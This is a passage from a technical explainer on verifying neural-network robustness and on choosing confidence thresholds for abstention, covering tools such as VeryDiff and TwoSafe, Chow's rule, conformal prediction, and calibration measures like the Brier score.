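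They also changed how the verifier compares two runs, so that they could show that a pruned network agrees with the original wherever the original is confident. A product network handles the two copies separately, which loses information. In the small example above, the verifier only bounds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ between $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)$ and $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+\tfrac12$. If it analyses two identical copies on the same input, their approximate values can differ by up to 0.5, although the real values are equal. These errors build up from layer to layer.

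Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, propagates a third zonotope that bounds the difference between the copies. If the first copy multiplies its values $x$ by weights $W_1$ and the second multiplies $y$ by $W_2$, then

$$W_1 x - W_2 y = W_1(x - y) + (W_1 - W_2)\,y$$

The new difference comes from the old difference and the change in weights, and it is exactly zero when both are zero. For a pair of ReLU units, the tool distinguishes nine cases, depending on whether each unit is always on, is always off, or can be either. In six of them, tracking the difference adds no new approximation.

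This didn't help to prove that two networks always give the same label. The original network might score "stop" only slightly above "yield", so even a tiny difference between the networks could reverse the order. Requiring a minimum confidence leaves room for such a difference. If the original's confidence is at least 0.9, "stop" leads by at least 2.20. If the verifier can show that pruning reduces the lead by at most 1, "stop" still leads by at least 1.20 in the pruned network.

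VeryDiff proved 77 such claims on networks that classify particle jets. The general-purpose verifier αβ-CROWN, which ranked first in the annual competition for neural network verifiers from 2021 to 2024, proved 18. VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster on the claims both proved. The comparison covers only proofs, because Teuber and colleagues concede that αβ-CROWN is better at searching for counterexamples. They also expect VeryDiff's advantage to shrink when the two networks' weights differ more.

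### From two networks to two inputs

Global robustness involves one network and two inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* adapts VeryDiff to this problem in a tool called TwoSafe. The main difficulty is describing the allowed input pairs at the start.

Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 1 and two inputs $x$ and $y$ may differ by at most 0.1. If both depend on the same variable, the tool considers only pairs with $x = y$ and misses real violations. If they depend on separate variables, it considers pairs as far apart as 0 and 1. If $y$ is $x$ plus a change of up to 0.1, then $y$ can reach 1.1, which is outside the region. The paper's solution, the differential halo zonotope, gives each input a large shared part and a small part of its own:

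$$x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ each range from −1 to 1. Both inputs cover exactly 0 to 1, and their difference, $0.05(b-c)$, never exceeds 0.1. The researchers used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that every allowed pair also has this form.

TwoSafe carries these shapes through the network and then checks every pair of different classes with a linear program. For the symmetric requirement, it tests whether one class could lead by the required gap in the first run while the other leads by the required gap in the second. For the asymmetric requirement, the lead in the second run can be zero. If this is impossible for every pair, the requirement holds.

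If a pair passes and the tool can't turn it into a real counterexample, the tool splits the problem. It has to split $a$, $b$ or $c$ rather than the input range, because checking 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 separately would miss the pair 0.49 and 0.51.

The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each requirement, with a limit of two hours per run. Each network was tested at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.99, though not always at the same ones.

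| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Classes | Distance | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle jets | 16 | 80 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

According to the paper, the 2024 method handled networks with up to about 15 ReLU units, so this is a large advance. When the researchers ran the 2024 method on the same networks, it handled only the law school one. On the particle-jet network it mostly returned spurious counterexamples, and on the activity-recognition network it ran out of memory every time.

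The number of units in a network does not reliably predict how hard a proof will be. TwoSafe needed less than three seconds for the asymmetric proofs on the activity-recognition network and never had to split the problem. That network's training included a penalty on large weights, which other work has found to make verification easier. The smaller ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, and its hardest proof took almost two hours and 168,798 splits.

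Most failures were timeouts, which neither prove nor disprove a requirement. On the particle-jet network, the checks for both requirements timed out at 0.6 and 0.7. On the activity-recognition network with the larger distance, the asymmetric check ran out of memory at 0.6 and 0.7 and timed out at 0.8 and 0.9, while the symmetric check timed out at 0.7 and 0.8.

TwoSafe found only one real counterexample, to the symmetric requirement on the activity-recognition network at a threshold of 0.6 and a distance of 0.01. The paper calls the asymmetric requirement inconclusive at the same settings, but the counterexample violates that requirement too, because it consists of two nearby inputs that get different labels, both with confidence above 0.6.

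### Building the requirement into the network

VeryDiff and TwoSafe are specialised tools, but Afzal and colleagues wanted to use existing verifiers, most of which work best with simple output conditions. The requirements they check can combine many conditions with "and" and "or". Rewriting such a combination as a plain list of alternatives can make it exponentially longer, and changing a verifier's code takes expert knowledge. So they add a few layers to the end of the network that calculate whether its output meets the requirement, which leaves the verifier only one number to check.

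Suppose a sign reader with three classes must give "stop" a confidence of at least 0.9. A lead of 2.89 over both rivals is enough, so the added layer calculates

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(2.89 - (z_S - z_Y)\bigr) + \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(2.89 - (z_S - z_L)\bigr)$$

Each term is zero if "stop" leads that rival by enough, and positive otherwise. For logits of 4, 0 and 1, both terms are zero and the requirement holds. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, $y$ is $1.89 + 0.89 = 2.78$, so the output fails the check.

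Combining "and" with "or" takes an extra step. In the example, zero means that all the conditions hold, while in the corresponding layer for "or", a positive number means that at least one does. To feed one kind of layer into the other, Afzal and colleagues subtract the first layer's output from a small constant, which reverses its meaning. This introduces a tolerance, which they set at 0.0001. A proof is still valid, but a counterexample may violate the conditions by slightly less than it seems to, although they saw no such errors in their experiments. The number of added units grows only in proportion to the length of the requirement.

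They ran 8,870 tests on networks that classify handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. Each requirement applied to the neighbourhood of a single image. On the digits, Marabou did better with the added layers than with a direct encoding of the requirement, and αβ-CROWN with the added layers did better still. For ordinary local robustness on the digits and CIFAR-10, the verifier proved the property in 72% of cases, found counterexamples in 16% and timed out on 13%.

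Relaxed robustness, which ignores mistakes below a confidence threshold, became easier to prove as the threshold rose, because fewer mistakes counted as violations and the verifier had a smaller space to search. On the digit networks, the verifier no longer timed out at the higher thresholds.

The traffic-sign networks were an exception. At each threshold tested up to 98%, αβ-CROWN found counterexamples in 42 of 45 tests, timed out in the other three and proved nothing. In one case, changing each pixel by at most 5 levels out of 255 made a network classify an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence. A confidence threshold can't filter out errors like this. Instead of ReLU, these networks use a function that jumps between −1 and 1, so they aren't continuous, and their confidence doesn't have to fall as the input moves from one label to another.

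The evidence for the 138-million-parameter network, which classifies ImageNet photographs, is thin. Afzal and colleagues ran only 18 tests per threshold, each looking for a change to one particular wrong class. For ordinary robustness, the verifier proved six cases, refuted one and timed out on eleven. It timed out on the same eleven at every confidence threshold. It also timed out on the refuted case at 60% and 80%, but proved it at 90%. One published example allows each pixel to change by only 0.00001. These results show that a verifier can process a network of this size, but not that it can usually prove or refute useful properties of one.

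Some of the successful checks were also trivial. Strong robustness applies only to images that the network classifies confidently, and the researchers first set the required confidence at about 57%. None of the digit images reached it, so every digit test passed without the verifier checking any neighbours. The researchers then lowered the requirement to 22%. When confidence also had to stay above a second threshold of more than 15%, the only tests that passed were those where the original image was still below 22%.

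### What a proof leaves out

Since robustness makes neither the labels right nor the confidence accurate, a proof doesn't replace measuring selective risk on labelled data.

A proof applies only to the inputs in its stated region, even when the requirement is called global. The activity-recognition proofs cover the full normalised range of all 561 inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs cover a much smaller part of that network's input space, with one input between 0.45 and 0.5 and another between −0.5 and −0.45, so they don't apply to aircraft measurements outside those ranges.

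The verifier usually analyses an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, warn that these differences can be large enough to invalidate many safety proofs. They give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the sigmoid:

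$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x| + 1}$$

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as its input increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of about 15.000003 is 0.93749994 because the computer rounds the denominator up. The order of operations also affects rounding, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware or with different software libraries.

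Extreme confidence thresholds are especially vulnerable to rounding. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so the threshold of 0.9999999 in three of the particle-jet proofs is less than two steps from 1. A system that compares rounded probabilities with such a threshold may select different inputs from the proof. Comparing logits avoids part of this problem, since the corresponding gap between logits is about 16.

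One could instead verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong.

For now, a more practical precaution is to prove a slightly stronger requirement than necessary. If rounding changes each logit by at most 0.01, it changes the gap between two logits by at most 0.02, and an engineer can allow for that in the proof. This works only if someone has shown that the 0.01 limit holds for the software and hardware in use. Counterexamples are easier to confirm, because anyone can run the deployed network on them and see whether it fails.

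## How is the threshold for abstaining chosen?

A proof or a test assumes a confidence threshold, so someone has to choose it first. One way is to compare how bad an error would be with how bad an abstention would be. Another is to fix an acceptable error rate and look for the threshold that achieves it.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs $c$ and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $1-p$ on average, while abstaining always costs $c$. The classifier should therefore answer when $1-p \le c$, which means

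$$p \ge 1 - c$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper was mentioned earlier. If having a person check an image costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the threshold is 0.9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is also 0.9 when a mistake costs 50 euros and a check costs 5.

The table shows the total cost for the 1,000 road-sign images at three values of $c$.

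| Threshold | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.7 | 115 | 135 | 165 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 150 | 270 |

Chow's rule gives thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for the three columns, and each gives the lowest cost in its column. With a threshold of 0.4, the classifier never abstains, because its confidence is never below 0.45. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so abstaining can't reduce the expected cost if it costs more than half as much as an error.

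Chow's rule needs the actual probability of being right, but a network supplies only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a sign reader is right 90% of the time when it reports 0.9 for "stop", but only 75% of the time when it reports 0.9 for "yield". If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.2, Chow's rule sets a single threshold of 0.8, which accepts both answers even though those "yield" answers have an average loss of 0.25. A threshold above 0.9 for "yield" alone would make the reader abstain in those cases.

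Separate thresholds are also needed when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 10 for answering "yield" at a stop sign, 1 for answering "stop" at a yield sign, and 0.5 for abstaining. If the sign is a stop sign with probability $p$ and otherwise a yield sign, the average penalty is $10p$ for "yield" and $1-p$ for "stop". "Yield" is worth answering only when $10p \le 0.5$, so its probability must be at least 0.95. "Stop" needs a probability of only 0.5. With more classes, the classifier likewise picks the label with the lowest average penalty, and abstains if that penalty is greater than the abstention penalty $c$.

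The label with the lowest expected loss isn't always the most probable one. At $p = 0.3$, the expected loss is 0.7 for answering "stop" and 3 for answering "yield". If the loss for abstaining were 0.8, the system should answer "stop" even though "yield" has a probability of 70%.

### The same rule for language models

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points.

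If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p > t$. It is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses $1 + t/(1-t) = 1/(1-t)$ points. An abstention therefore costs $1-t$ times as much as an error, and Chow's threshold of $1-c$ equals $t$. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

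A year later the same researchers tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They asked four leading models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) 4,326 factual questions. They used an equivalent scoring rule, with a reward of $t$ for abstaining and no penalty for errors. When they converted the results to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores. The models would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question, so they were badly overconfident even though their instructions included the scoring rule.

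The scoring rule also changed which version of a model looked better. Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 because the model withheld some right answers. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Training a single model to follow any target has been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt produced a model that ignored the target. The training method scored a group of answers to the same question, then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. Right answers score 1 at either target, while wrong answers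 score −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9. After the subtraction and division, the scores are 1 and −1 at both targets, so the larger penalty has no effect.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the scores at high targets as training went on, because penalties that grow without limit make training unstable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target in its prompt, but its accuracy was still well short of 90%, so testing is needed to show whether a model meets its target. The shortfall was worst on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, where accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target.

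A model can also apply the rule partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from a language model's internal state, the chance that its final answer will be right. The system stops writing as soon as this estimate falls below the reward for abstaining. On a set of olympiad problems, the model Phi-3 answered 16% correctly when it attempted them all. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for other methods of choosing when to abstain.

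### Limits on errors or on coverage

Chow's rule is easy to apply when the costs are known, but they often aren't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to match penalties to real harm, since the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. An organisation may find it easier to set a limit, such as at most 5% of answers being wrong. It then chooses the lowest threshold that keeps selective risk within the limit, because a lower threshold means higher coverage. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can instead set a minimum coverage and accept the lowest selective risk available at that coverage. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, trace both formulations to 2005 work by Tadeusz Pietraszek.

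A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold rises, so an engineer can compare all the options at once. The road-sign classifier's curve has only three points because the classifier outputs only three levels of confidence. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, drew such curves for six language models that judged scientific claims. The models differed little in accuracy when they answered every question, but withholding the least confident answers substantially reduced errors. A team choosing between similar models may therefore gain more from a good threshold than from a different model.

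With so few confidence levels, a threshold can give an error rate far above or below the limit. If the limit is 8%, a threshold of 0.7 allows too many errors, while 0.9 leaves coverage at 60%. The classifier could instead answer every image with confidence 0.95 and a random 35% of those with confidence 0.75. It would then answer about 706 images and get 8% of them wrong. This raises coverage, but the classifier would answer some images and abstain on others with the same confidence.

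A risk limit also makes the decision on one image depend on all the others. Suppose the road-sign test set gained 1,200 easy images that the classifier always gets right with high confidence. At a threshold of 0.7, it would now make 105 errors in 2,100 answers, which just meets the 5% limit. The classifier could then answer the 300 images with confidence 0.75 instead of sending them to a human reviewer, although each answer would still have a 25% chance of being wrong. Under Chow's rule, adding easy images would not change the threshold, which depends only on costs.

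### Two overlapping classes

*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) uses an example that we can solve exactly. Each case has a single measurement $x$, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean 0 for low-risk cases and mean 2 for high-risk cases. The two classes are equally common.

If a classifier must always answer, its best rule is to label cases above 1 "high risk" and cases below 1 "low risk". The classes overlap, so this rule is still wrong on 15.9% of cases, the share of each class that lies on the wrong side of 1. To get its error rate down to 5%, the classifier has to abstain on some cases.

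From the two normal densities, the probability that a case is high-risk is $1/(1+e^{-2(x-1)})$. Confidence in the likelier label therefore depends only on the distance $d$ between $x$ and 1:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}$$

Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the classifier abstains whenever $x$ is closer to 1 than $d$, it gives a wrong answer with probability $\Phi(-1-d)$ and a right one with probability $\Phi(1-d)$. Its selective risk is

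$$\frac{\Phi(-1-d)}{\Phi(-1-d) + \Phi(1-d)}$$

At $d = 0.907$, 2.8% of all cases get a wrong answer and 53.7% a right one. Selective risk is then 5%, coverage is about 57%, and confidence at the edge of the abstention region is 0.86. Other thresholds give the following results:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 15.9% | 50% |
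| 0.70 | 80% | 9.7% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 67% | 6.8% | 20% |
| 0.86 | 57% | 5.0% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 48% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 2.1% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

As with the road-sign classifier, the threshold is only the minimum confidence for answering. With a threshold of 0.86, the average confidence over all the answers is 95%, and the error rate is 14% only for cases right at the threshold. Using a threshold of 0.95 to meet a 5% error limit would meet it easily but cut coverage from 57% to 33%.

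A limit on errors implies how bad an abstention is relative to an error, and that ratio equals the error rate at the threshold. By Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.86 is right when an abstention is 14% as bad as an error. If a human review is only 2% as bad as an error, the threshold should be 0.98, and a 5% limit is too lax.

Ndaoud and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are exact, abstaining on the cases with probabilities closest to 1/2 gives the lowest selective risk for any given coverage. So in this example, no other rule with 57% coverage could have a selective risk below 5%.

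They also argue that a small number of abstentions is often enough. This doesn't match an example that withholds 43% of cases because their result is about very strict limits and well-separated classes. If the two means were 7.6 apart instead of 2, forced answers would be wrong about 72 times in a million, and abstaining on 0.2% of cases would reduce that to once in a million.

### Guarantees from held-out data

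In the two-class example we know the exact distributions. An engineer with a real classifier has to estimate its selective risk from held-out data, meaning labelled cases not used in training. A threshold can look safe on this data by chance, so the engineer needs a bound on the true risk that accounts for sampling error.

Suppose an engineer fixes a threshold in advance and the classifier makes no errors in 299 accepted cases. If the true selective risk were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no errors would be at most $0.99^{299} = 0.0495$. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. The 95% describes the method, which across many projects would lead engineers to approve a threshold with a risk of 1% or more at most 5% of the time.

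If there are some errors, the bound is the highest risk at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing that many errors or fewer. The road-sign classifier made 30 errors in 600 answers, which gives a bound of about 6.7%, so these data aren't enough to certify a 5% limit. With 20 errors, the bound would have been below 5%.

Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee, because each new test is another chance for an unsafe threshold to pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold equally among the tests. With 20 thresholds, each test gets 0.25%, and certifying a risk below 1% takes 597 accepted cases without an error instead of 299.

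Geifman and El-Yaniv used this correction in their 2017 work on deep networks. Their procedure starts in the middle of the sorted confidences. If the binomial bound there is within the limit, it tries a lower threshold next. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so a search over 1,000 held-out cases takes 10 steps, and each test gets a tenth of the permitted failure probability.

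The engineer can avoid dividing the 5% among the thresholds by testing them in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first failure and keeping the last threshold that passed. This procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Alternatively, the engineer can choose a threshold on one dataset and test only that threshold on another dataset.

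Strict thresholds are hard to certify because they leave few accepted cases from which to estimate the error rate. If a classifier accepts only 40 held-out cases and gets them all right, the 95% upper bound on its selective risk is still 7.2%. Yu and Liu point out that standard conformal methods control an average over all inputs, whereas selective risk is a ratio whose denominator, the share of accepted cases, is random.

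Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, apply binomial bounds to the confidence values themselves. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee that may fail with a small, stated probability. The method sorts held-out cases into bins by confidence and computes a range for the true accuracy of each bin. With three bins and a 5% chance of failure overall, each bin gets a third of the 5%. For the road-sign classifier the ranges are:

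| Reported confidence | Right | Range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 570 of 600 | 92% to 97% |
| 0.45 | 45 of 100 | 33% to 57% |

A system that must be right at least 90% of the time when it acts can use the lower end of each range. It can act on predictions in the first bin, where the lower end is 92%. Park and colleagues use such bounds for a robot that keeps moving only while it is confident that the next move is safe. They also use them to combine a fast classifier with a slow, accurate one. The fast one answers when its confidence is above a threshold chosen to limit how many extra errors this causes.

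The guarantee holds however good the original confidences are, and the ranges will show if they are useless. But each range describes the average accuracy of a bin, so, like ECE, it doesn't show how error rates differ within the bin. The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees its set coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label. Suppose we want 90% set coverage and have 99 held-out images. For each image, we record the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. We use the tenth lowest of these 99 probabilities, say 0.3, as the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.3.

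The guarantee holds because, if the new image is like the held-out ones, the probability of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the true label only if that probability is among the lowest ten, which has a 10% chance of happening. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) notes that this works for any finite number of held-out cases and needs only exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases carries no information.

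If "stop" has a probability of 0.95, the set is {stop}. If "stop" has 0.60 and "yield" 0.39, the set is {stop, yield}. A system that needs a single label can act on one-label sets and abstain on all others.

With 90% set coverage, fewer than 90% of the one-label answers may be right. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get all three labels and 400 get one. The three-label sets always contain the true label, so all 100 misses that 90% coverage allows can fall among the 400 one-label answers, making 25% of them wrong. In general, if sets miss the true label with probability $\alpha$ and a share $s$ of inputs get a one-label set, the error rate among one-label answers can be as high as $\alpha/s$.

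The two normal classes reach this maximum. For 95% set coverage, each set should contain every label with a probability of at least 0.216. The 69% of cases with a confidence above 0.784 then get one label. Sets with two labels always contain the true one, so all the errors are in the one-label answers, which have an error rate of 0.05/0.69, or 7.3%. Lowering that rate to 5% would require 97.2% set coverage.

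### Guarantees for the accepted cases

Recent work aims to control the error rate of accepted cases directly. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* first decides which inputs to accept, then builds prediction sets for them that limit risk, while trying to keep the sets small. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) offers a marginal guarantee, which limits the harm from accepted outputs averaged over all inputs, and a selective guarantee, which limits the harm averaged over accepted outputs only. Harm can be measured by any number, such as the size of an error, not just as right or wrong.

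Yu and Liu describe a method that uses e-values. For each input, it computes a number $E \ge 0$ such that the average of $L \times E$ is at most 1, where $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the system answers only when $E \ge 1/\alpha$, then $\alpha E$ is at least 1 for every answer it gives. The share of all inputs it answers wrongly is therefore, on average, no more than the average of $\alpha \times L \times E$, which is at most $\alpha$.

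This calculation gives a marginal limit, which allows a high error rate among the answers when coverage is low. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* therefore has a separate version for selective risk, which doesn't need a bound that holds at every candidate threshold at once. Yu and Liu object that the e-value method they describe gives no lower bound on how often the system will answer.

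### Separate limits for each class

A classifier can meet an overall error limit and still make many errors in a rare class, like the spam filter that labels every message harmless. Kalan and colleagues therefore set a separate error limit for each of two classes and look for the rule that meets both limits while abstaining least.

Their method learns two regions, one for each class. The region for class 0 must contain all but a share $\alpha_0$ of class 0, and the region for class 1 all but a share $\alpha_1$ of class 1. An input in only one region gets that region's label, and the system abstains where the regions overlap. (Inputs in neither region can get the label 0 without breaking either limit.)

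Return to the two normal classes and suppose that at most 1% of high-risk cases may get the label "low risk", while 10% of low-risk cases may get the label "high risk". The system answers "low risk" below −0.33 and "high risk" above 1.28, and abstains in between:

| True class | Wrong answer | Abstention | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| Low risk | 10% | 53% | 37% |

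The classifier abstains on 38% of cases overall. Its confidence thresholds are 0.93 for "low risk" and 0.64 for "high risk". The thresholds differ because of the error limits, so no one has to put a number on how bad it is to miss a high-risk case.

These limits count errors as a share of all cases in a class, including those on which the system abstains. With limits of 5% for both classes, the system answers 69% of cases and gets 7.3% of those wrong, the same figures as for the conformal sets. The 7.3% matters more than the 5% limits for deciding how far to trust an answer. Kalan and colleagues cite Hanczar and Dougherty (2008), who set limits for each class among answered cases only.

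Such a rule, when learned from data, abstains more often than the best possible rule. Kalan and colleagues prove that this excess shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labelled examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

In one construction, any rule that keeps both error rates strictly below their limits must abstain on every input, even if the distribution is fully known. The basic method therefore lets each error rate exceed its limit by a small amount, which shrinks as data accumulate.

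A second version meets the limits on average by choosing between two regions at random. If the learned region might miss 6% of a class and the limit is 5%, the method uses that region with probability 5/6 and otherwise uses a region that contains everything, and so misses nothing. The expected error is then $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 6\% = 5\%$. But the random draw happens only once, when the rule is built, so there is a 5/6 chance that the system in use is the one that may miss 6%.

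## Does greater decisiveness cost calibration?

A classifier can give more high-confidence answers without reporting less accurate probabilities, up to a limit set by its accuracy. In practice, however, some training methods that improve calibration also make a classifier worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it has to abstain more often to reach the same error rate.

### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

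The road-sign classifier is right on 840 of 1,000 images. Suppose two other classifiers give the same labels, but one reports a confidence of 0.84 for every image and the other reports 0.99. At a threshold of 0.9, coverage would be 60% for the road-sign classifier, 0% for the one that reports 0.84 and 100% for the one that reports 0.99. The first two are calibrated, and the third is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

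The Brier score is the average squared difference between a classifier's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. An answer given with 0.95 confidence has a squared difference of 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where the score comes from. Group the images by reported confidence. Let $w_b$ be the share of images in group $b$, $c_b$ their confidence, $a_b$ their accuracy and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. Then

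$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_b w_b (a_b - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_b w_b (c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

Resolution is high when some groups are much more accurate than others. Miscalibration is zero when every group's confidence equals its accuracy.

| Classifier | Coverage at 0.9 | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
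|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign classifier | 60% | 0.134 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.110 |
| Always 0.84 | 0% | 0.134 | 0 | 0 | 0.134 |
| Always 0.99 | 100% | 0.134 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.157 |

The road-sign classifier is more decisive at this threshold than the classifier that always reports 0.84, and just as well calibrated. It scores better because it distinguishes easy images from hard ones. The classifier that always reports 0.99 is even more decisive, but it doesn't distinguish between images, so its extra confidence is all miscalibration.

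A calibrated classifier's average confidence must equal its accuracy, so one that is right 84% of the time can't report 0.9 or more for every image. Its coverage at 0.9 is highest when it reports exactly 0.9 for as many images as possible and the minimum for the rest, which is 1/3 with three classes. Solving $0.9c + (1-c)/3 = 0.84$ gives a coverage of 89%. Calibration doesn't rule out more decisiveness up to that point. Whether a real classifier can get there depends on whether the images contain enough information to tell likely mistakes from likely successes.

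*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a lower (better) Brier score doesn't show that calibration has improved. Replacing the constant confidence of 0.84 with the road-sign classifier's three confidence levels lowers the score by 0.025, even though calibration is perfect both before and after.

The Brier score also misleads when it is applied only to the top label and the classifiers being compared differ in accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes, with confidence 0.1, scores 0.09, which is lower, and so better, than the road-sign classifier's score. Adding up the squared errors for all the classes avoids this problem. The random guesser then scores 0.90 and the road-sign classifier about 0.24, if each wrong class is equally likely and gets an equal share of the remaining probability.

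### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Weather forecasters faced the same question earlier. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but not very useful. In 2007 the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery proposed that forecasters maximise sharpness, or how concentrated their forecasts are, subject to calibration. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) explains that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration compares them with what happened.

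This principle removes the conflict by requiring calibration first and comparing sharpness only among classifiers that meet that requirement. It rules out the classifier that always reports 0.99, which is miscalibrated, and favours the road-sign classifier over the other calibrated one because it is sharper. For calibrated classifiers with the same accuracy, resolution is the variance of the reported confidence, so the sharpest one also has the best Brier score. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) states a more general version, in which minimising loss is equivalent to maximising sharpness as long as the forecasts are fully calibrated.

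The condition has to be strict. If a designer checks only that average confidence equals accuracy, a classifier could pass by reporting 1.0 for 680 of the 1,000 images, chosen at random, and 0.5 for the other 320. Its average confidence would be 0.84, equal to its accuracy, and its confidence would vary more than twice as much as the road-sign classifier's. But it would be right 84% of the time in both groups, so the variation would not show which answers are more likely to be right, and its Brier score would be 0.189, the worst of all.

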